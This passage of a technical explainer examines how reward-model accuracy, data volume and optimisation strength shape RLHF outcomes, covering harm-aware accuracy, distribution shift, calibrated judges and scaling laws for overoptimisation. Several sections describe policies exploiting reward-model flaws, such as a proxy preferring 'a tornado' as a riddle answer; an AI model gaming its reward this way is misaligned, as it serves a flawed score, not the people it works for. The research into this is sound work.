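Ordinary accuracy counts all these mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which forgives mistakes that are unlikely to affect training. It counts a comparison as correct if

$$r_{\text{rejected}} < \max\{r_{\text{chosen}},\ \bar r\}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's own answers to that prompt, estimated from 10 samples. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. If the policy's answers average 0.9, the mistake is forgiven, because training pushes the policy away from both answers. If they average 0.3, it still counts as a mistake.

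The measure therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model, which is also a limitation. If a policy writes much better answers than those in the test set, most test answers fall below the policy's average, and even a reward model that ranks them badly gets a high score.

Shang and colleagues tested the measure by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on each of 13 reward models. ArmoRM was again the gold reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in the gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The predictions were much worse when the team measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help, so mistakes on rare answers are probably not the main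 reason that accuracy predicts poorly.

Harm-aware accuracy can be only a small improvement over ordinary accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the four policies, the rank correlation with the rise in the gold score was about 0.14 for ordinary accuracy and 0.29 for harm-aware accuracy.

| Reward model | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Rise in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias 8B | 86.4% | 92.6% | 0.278 |
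| GRM 3B | 85.0% | 93.0% | 0.374 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 82.8% | 89.2% | 0.220 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (Llama) | 79.6% | 89.0% | 0.238 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | 87.8% | 0.329 |

A developer who picked the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy would have chosen OffsetBias and missed about 26% of the best available gain. Using harm-aware accuracy, the developer would have chosen GRM, which gave the best result of the 13 reward models. But its lead over OffsetBias was only 0.4 points, or two comparisons out of 500, so this success could easily be luck. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest ordinary accuracy but gave the second-best result. The Skywork model had the highest RewardBench 2 score, 84.1, but gave the second-worst result.

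InternLM2 is the clearest example of why a single accuracy figure cannot describe a reward model's value. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8% whichever policy it trained, yet it raised the gold score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.220 and lowered that of the 1-billion-parameter version by 1.945. Its harm-aware accuracy was at least lower for the smaller policy, at 85.0%, consistent with that policy's worse result.

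### The policy moves away from the test set

Even a measure that accounts for the starting policy can go out of date, because reinforcement learning changes the policy. During training, the policy produces more of the answers that score well, and these can be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. This change is called distribution shift.

The Llama 2 team addressed this shift by collecting annotations in repeated rounds, so that its reward models would learn preferences among Llama 2's own answers. If the chat model had learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model, annotators could reject those answers in the next round, and the next reward model could learn from their choices.

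The Pythia experiment shows why reward models need fresh data and how a fixed test can hide that need. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs scored highest of the five on UltraFeedback answers, at 76.2%, but lowest on the policy's own answers, at 58.7%. A developer choosing by the first figure would have picked the model least suited to training that policy. The researchers found that reward models with high accuracy on the fixed test but low accuracy on the policy's answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

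Mixing old and new data seems to do little harm to accuracy. The reward model with a quarter of its prompts from UltraFeedback was 0.4 points less accurate on the policy's answers than the one trained only on such answers, but 10.2 points more accurate on UltraFeedback. This fits Meta's decision to keep older and public data in its training mixture.

A reward model's score on a fixed test set can rise while its accuracy on the current chat model's answers rises more slowly or falls. Developers can check for this by testing each reward model on comparisons of the newest chat model's answers before adding those comparisons to the training data. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons per batch, enough to measure accuracy on that batch to within about three percentage points. Because later batches were harder, a developer would need to test the old and new reward models on the same new batch.

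### Measuring a reward during training

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured how well rewards worked on a policy's own answers throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, where a program could check every answer. Two of the rewards came from judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. One judge was the unmodified model, and its reward came from the probability it gave to calling an answer correct. The other had extra training in making decisions. They adjusted both judges' probabilities using the same 1,024 labelled answers, written by four other language models, and then kept the adjustment fixed.

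Each run produced 25,600 answers. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a judge gives and how often the answers were correct. The table's last column gives the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| Reward used for training | Ranking accuracy | Calibration error | MATH500 after training |
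|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random reward | – | – | 72.8% |
| Unmodified judge | 94.3% | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Decision-trained judge | 95.6% | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The decision-trained judge had about half the calibration error, and its scores showed no sign of drifting from the truth during training. The policy trained with it finished 1.3 points ahead of the one trained with the unmodified judge, but the 95% interval ran from −0.5 to 3.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore do not claim that either judge trains a better policy.

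Their explanation is that many prompts gave the better judge little chance to help. GRPO learns from differences between the eight answers in a group, and in 57% of groups the answers were either all correct or all wrong. Ranking correct answers above wrong ones more reliably could affect only the other 43%. In groups with just one correct answer, the decision-trained judge gave it the top score 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the unmodified judge.

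Chat answers are rarely simply right or wrong, but something similar can happen when all of a policy's answers to a prompt are about equally good. A more accurate reward model then has few real differences to detect. The growing share of close pairs in Meta's data suggests that this may become more common as a chat model improves.

In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong. The decision-trained judge now also gave partial credit for correct steps before the first error. It still ranked answers fairly well, with 89% accuracy, but it had become overconfident. On average, it gave answers a 28% probability of being correct, when only 17% were. The earlier adjustment, based on other models' answers to problems of mixed difficulty, no longer fitted.

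With partial credit included, correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. That gap of 0.32 is about a third of the gap of 1 between right and wrong answers under the answer key. The researchers used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so smaller gaps led to smaller updates. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key, though this difference too was within the margin of error.

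Adding the judge's partial credit to the answer key gave the highest score, 75.7%. The partial credit let the policy learn from the 42% to 51% of groups in which every answer was wrong. The gain over the answer key alone was again too small to rule out chance. All these results come from single runs of one small policy, and the researchers work for the company that built the decision-trained judge. When they evaluated one saved policy twice, its MATH500 scores differed by about a point, nearly as much as the gap between the two judges.

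## How much chat quality does more preference data buy?

To measure how chat quality depends on the amount of preference data, researchers have to train reward models on many amounts of data, optimise a policy against each one and judge its answers at many stages. Human judges would be too expensive, so researchers have used another reward model as the judge. In these experiments, more data raised the best quality a policy could reach, but with diminishing returns. On the curve fitted to the largest experiment, doubling the dataset from 300,000 comparisons would add less than a tenth of the improvement gained by growing it from 600 to 300,000.

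### Replacing people with a gold reward model

In some experiments, a gold reward model replaces the human labellers, and its scores count as true quality. As in ordinary RLHF, researchers train a reward model on the labelled comparisons and optimise a policy against it. This reward model, called the proxy, is smaller than the gold model. Researchers then score the policy's answers with both models, and any gap between the scores shows how far the proxy misjudged those answers.

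Comparing two policies of similar quality takes thousands of human ratings, and Gao and colleagues point out that fitting a curve requires many such measurements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used about 1.05 million answers for testing alone. Having people rate each answer three times would take more than 3 million judgements, over twice the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

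A gold model avoids this cost but leaves out one source of error. In a forum discussion of their results, Gao and colleagues described three places where RLHF can go wrong. The reward model may fail on answers unlike its training data, it may fit the training labels imperfectly, and the labels may not reflect what people want. Gold-model experiments capture only the first two, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. The gold model and the proxy may also share mistakes, which would make the proxy look better than it is.

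### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most of their policies had 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred, and the team kept a tenth of them for testing.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as the number of samples in best-of-N increased.

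| N | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

At N = 10 the proxy selected the usual solution, a sponge, but at N = 100 it selected a tornado, which it scored much higher and the gold model scored much lower. This is an example of overoptimisation. In the last row, the gold model also scored a pothole above a sponge, which shows a weakness of the method.

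Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score $R$, measured from the starting policy's average, fits

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it.

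The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero and the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Gao and colleagues plotted their constants rather than listing them, so the next table uses made-up values, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Scores are in standard deviations of the gold score.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Approximate N | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
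| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 0.8 (peak) |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Best-of-6 already achieves three quarters of the maximum gain, and sampling 22,000 answers gives no better result than sampling six. If a better reward model halved $\beta$, the peak would double to 1.6 but would move to 24 million samples. A developer using best-of-N would then never reach the peak and would only see quality keep rising with more samples.

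Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to N = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement-learning formula must be wrong very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

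*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence when quality was measured by GPT-4's choices. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

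### The effects of reward-model size and data volume

Larger proxies raised the peak. With 90,000 training comparisons, both best-of-N constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ fixed at every size and let only $\beta$ fall. The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so small changes in $\beta$ matter. For example, with an invented $\alpha$ of 0.8, lowering $\beta$ from 0.40 to 0.35 raises the peak by 16% and moves it from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 13.1. Hou and colleagues also found a modest gain from larger reward models in experiments with real policy training.

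A larger policy did not overoptimize the reward model any sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This result is tentative because it rests on only two policy sizes.

More data also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. But the constants changed less regularly than with reward model size, and Gao and colleagues wrote that their scaling with data was "not as cleanly described". They therefore gave no formula for how much doubling the data would help.

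With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size barely improved on guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693, and the gold score after optimisation was correspondingly poor. To check whether the proxies had trained for too few steps, the team compared training on repeated data with training on new data.

| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
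| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons was about the same for large and small proxy reward models. This similarity contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so the threshold may be specific to this setup.

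The experiment also gives some support to using held-out results as a guide to chat quality. Proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons tended to give similar gold scores at best-of-1,000, whether they reached that loss by being larger or by training on more data. Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak. All the proxies learned from one gold model, whereas developers often compare reward models with different training data and base models.

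### A formula that combines data and optimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies the formula for data that Gao and colleagues lacked. According to its main result, the greatest possible gain in quality grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. Whichever of $\log M$ and $K$ is smaller sets the limit, and raising the other one brings nothing.

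The proof uses a simplified setting with a pool of answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The starting policy chooses without regard to quality, so its answers average $\mu$. Each comparison shows which of two answers in the pool is better. At answer time, each answer is available with probability $p$, and the improved policy picks one of the available answers. Its gain, $\Delta$, is the average quality of its answers minus $\mu$.

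The limit set by $K$ comes from how rare very good answers are. Under the starting policy, the quality $R$ of the chosen answer follows the normal distribution, so for any positive number $t$ the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. A standard inequality from information theory limits how far a change of policy can raise the average of any quantity $f$. The new average is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. Setting $f = t(R-\mu)$ gives

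$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Raising average quality by one standard deviation therefore requires a divergence of at least 0.5, by two at least 2, and by three at least 4.5. Best-of-64 has a divergence of 3.2, so it can raise average quality by at most about 2.5 standard deviations with any reward model.

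The limit set by $M$ comes from how few answers the data covers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The data contains no information about the others, whose expected quality remains $\mu$, so the whole gain has to come from answers that appear in the comparisons. It can't exceed $Z$, the lead over $\mu$ of the best available answer among them, or zero if none is above $\mu$. Since the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum, the average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most $1 + 2pM e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is no more than $(1+2pM)e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms then gives

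$$\Delta \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

which has the same form as before with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. The best choice of $t$ gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The logarithm reflects a familiar property of normal distributions, that the best of many draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 100 draws averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2.

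Both limits apply at once, so the formula takes their minimum. The researchers also show that a policy can achieve gains of this order. They use the $M$ comparisons to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws about $e^K$ answers at random from this set and picks the highest-ranked. With noisy Bradley-Terry labels, they rank each answer by its share of wins, and the errors average out once each answer has been compared with enough others.

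This construction ranks only $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, while the upper limit allows for $2M$. Since $\log\sqrt{2M}$ is half of $\log 2M$, the guaranteed gain on large datasets is about 71% of the upper limit when data is the constraint. The theory therefore shows how the gain grows but not its exact size.

### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

The researchers tested the formula on proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model wrote the answers for the comparisons. The prompts came from the Arena website, and each supplied 300 comparisons. The training sets ranged from two prompts to 1,000.

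The same chat model then wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, the researchers calculated the average gold score of best-of-N for values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average. They also tried exponential tilting, which weights each of the 8,192 answers in proportion to $e^{\text{score}\times\text{strength}}$. This approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach if it worked perfectly.

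They fitted a line $a + b f(M)$ to the peak gains, trying four choices of $f$. The table shows four of their ten settings. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, noiseless, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
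| 4 billion, noiseless, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten settings, $R^2$ for the square-root-logarithmic curve ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. The results rule out gains proportional to the amount of data or to its square root.

### What another doubling would add

Growing the dataset 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling the dataset to 600,000 raises the term by less than 3%, to 3.65.

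These percentages describe the term $\sqrt{\log M}$, not chat quality, which isn't proportional to the term because the fitted line has an intercept, $a$. If $b$ were 1 and $a$ were −2, for example, the same 500-fold increase would almost triple the gain, from 0.53 to 1.55, and the next doubling would add 6% instead of 3%.

Comparing differences avoids this problem because the intercept cancels out. The term rises by 1.02 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and by 0.096 when the data doubles to 600,000. Whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, that doubling gives about 9% of the improvement from the first 500-fold increase. The doubling from 600 to 1,200 comparisons gives about 13% of that improvement and requires only 600 new comparisons instead of 300,000.

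The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much Meta's later annotation helped, if the curve holds for human labels and larger models. The last seven weekly batches, about 1.14 million comparisons, raise the term by 0.22, about a fifth of the rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Accuracy showed similar diminishing returns.

### Is it really a square root?

We can't tell from the experiment whether the gain follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ or plain $\log M$. If we scale the two curves to meet at both ends of the range tested, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. Plain $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, but statistical tests found no reliable difference between the two curves for that proxy. The tests favoured the square root for the larger proxies when labels were noiseless.

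Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add another 59% of the rise seen so far if that rise follows the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, or 74% if it follows the logarithm itself.

The dataset also grew in an unusual way, with every prompt supplying the same number of comparisons, so the number of prompts rose 500-fold too. New prompts may have produced much of the gain. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts as they went, and a dataset of 300,000 comparisons built that way would cover far more than 1,000 prompts, so it could lie on a different curve.

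The proof also assumes that the policy chooses among answers that appear in the comparisons, and that the data gives no information about any other answer. In the experiment, however, the proxy scored new answers to new prompts, so it had to generalise, which is the main job of a reward model. The square-root-logarithmic curve still fitted, but the proof does not explain why.

The proof also doesn't account for overoptimisation. It assumes an ideal reward model whose score for each answer equals the answer's expected quality given the comparisons. Optimising harder against such a model may stop improving answers but can't make them worse. Real proxies overrate some answers, so the researchers recorded the peak of each curve. They located that peak with the gold model, which a developer training on human preferences doesn't have. The measured gains are therefore what a developer would get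 by always stopping at the peak.

The theory assumes that answer quality is normally distributed, which is only roughly true. The researchers plotted the gold scores for four test prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. Very good answers may therefore be rarer than the theory assumes, and selecting among more answers would then improve quality less than it predicts.

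The shape of the proxy's errors could matter more. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a KL penalty can fail if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. The paper also shows that if the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true quality.

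Finally, the experiment did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. Tilting only reweights answers that the starting policy has already generated, so its agreement with best-of-N is not an independent check. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the per-token divergence between best-of-N and the ideal KL-penalised policy goes to zero as sequences grow longer. Reinforcement learning can move the policy towards answers that the starting model would almost never generate, and it can stall when reward variance is low, however much data the reward model was trained on. The researchers list human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

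### How hard should a developer optimise?

Taken literally, the formula implies that a developer should match the KL budget to the amount of data. Only more optimisation helps while $K$ is below $\log M$, and only more annotation helps once $K$ exceeds it. But the theory leaves the crossover very uncertain. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8. If every answer is available, the upper limit puts the crossover at about 1,500 comparisons, while the construction that ranks $\sqrt{2M}$ answers puts it at 4.5 million. In the experiment, gains continued well past 1,500 comparisons.

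Even the construction is too optimistic about small datasets. It implies that fewer than 300 comparisons would be enough for best-of-64, but Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat guessing. The construction leaves out the data a reward model needs to learn to judge unfamiliar answers. In practice, more data probably helps at every level of optimisation, as in Wen and colleagues' noise model, where a more accurate reward model improves best-of-N for any N.

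A developer can still conclude that the safe amount of optimisation grows slowly with the data. In the construction, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the largest useful N about 23-fold, from about 90 samples to about 2,100.

A KL limit found for best-of-N can't be carried over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, partly because each step builds on the one before. It also reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-N. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of around 10 before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence.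 It worked like stopping training early, though they warned that this may depend on training settings.

Collecting data in rounds may do more than collecting a larger amount at once. If a developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the reinforcement-learning formula implies an extra gain of

$$\beta d \log k$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak for a single reward model is 1.09, at $d = 2.72$. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give 1.84. This assumes that each new reward model works as well for the current policy as the first did for the starting one, and that the distances add up. The formula can't hold for many short rounds, because the predicted gain would grow without limit as rounds were added. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, but it supports Meta's practice of collecting fresh comparisons for each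 version of Llama 2.

Raychev and colleagues found that the benefit of a more accurate judge can depend heavily on when policy training stops. They compared two 4-billion-parameter judges that reason before choosing, one trained on the gold model's labels and the other used as released. The trained judge agreed with the gold model on 83.2% of held-out pairs, compared with 60.0% for the released one. The story-writing policy trained with the more accurate judge reached a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy trained with the released judge. The preference data would therefore have helped a developer who stopped near the peak but slightly hurt one who trained to the end.
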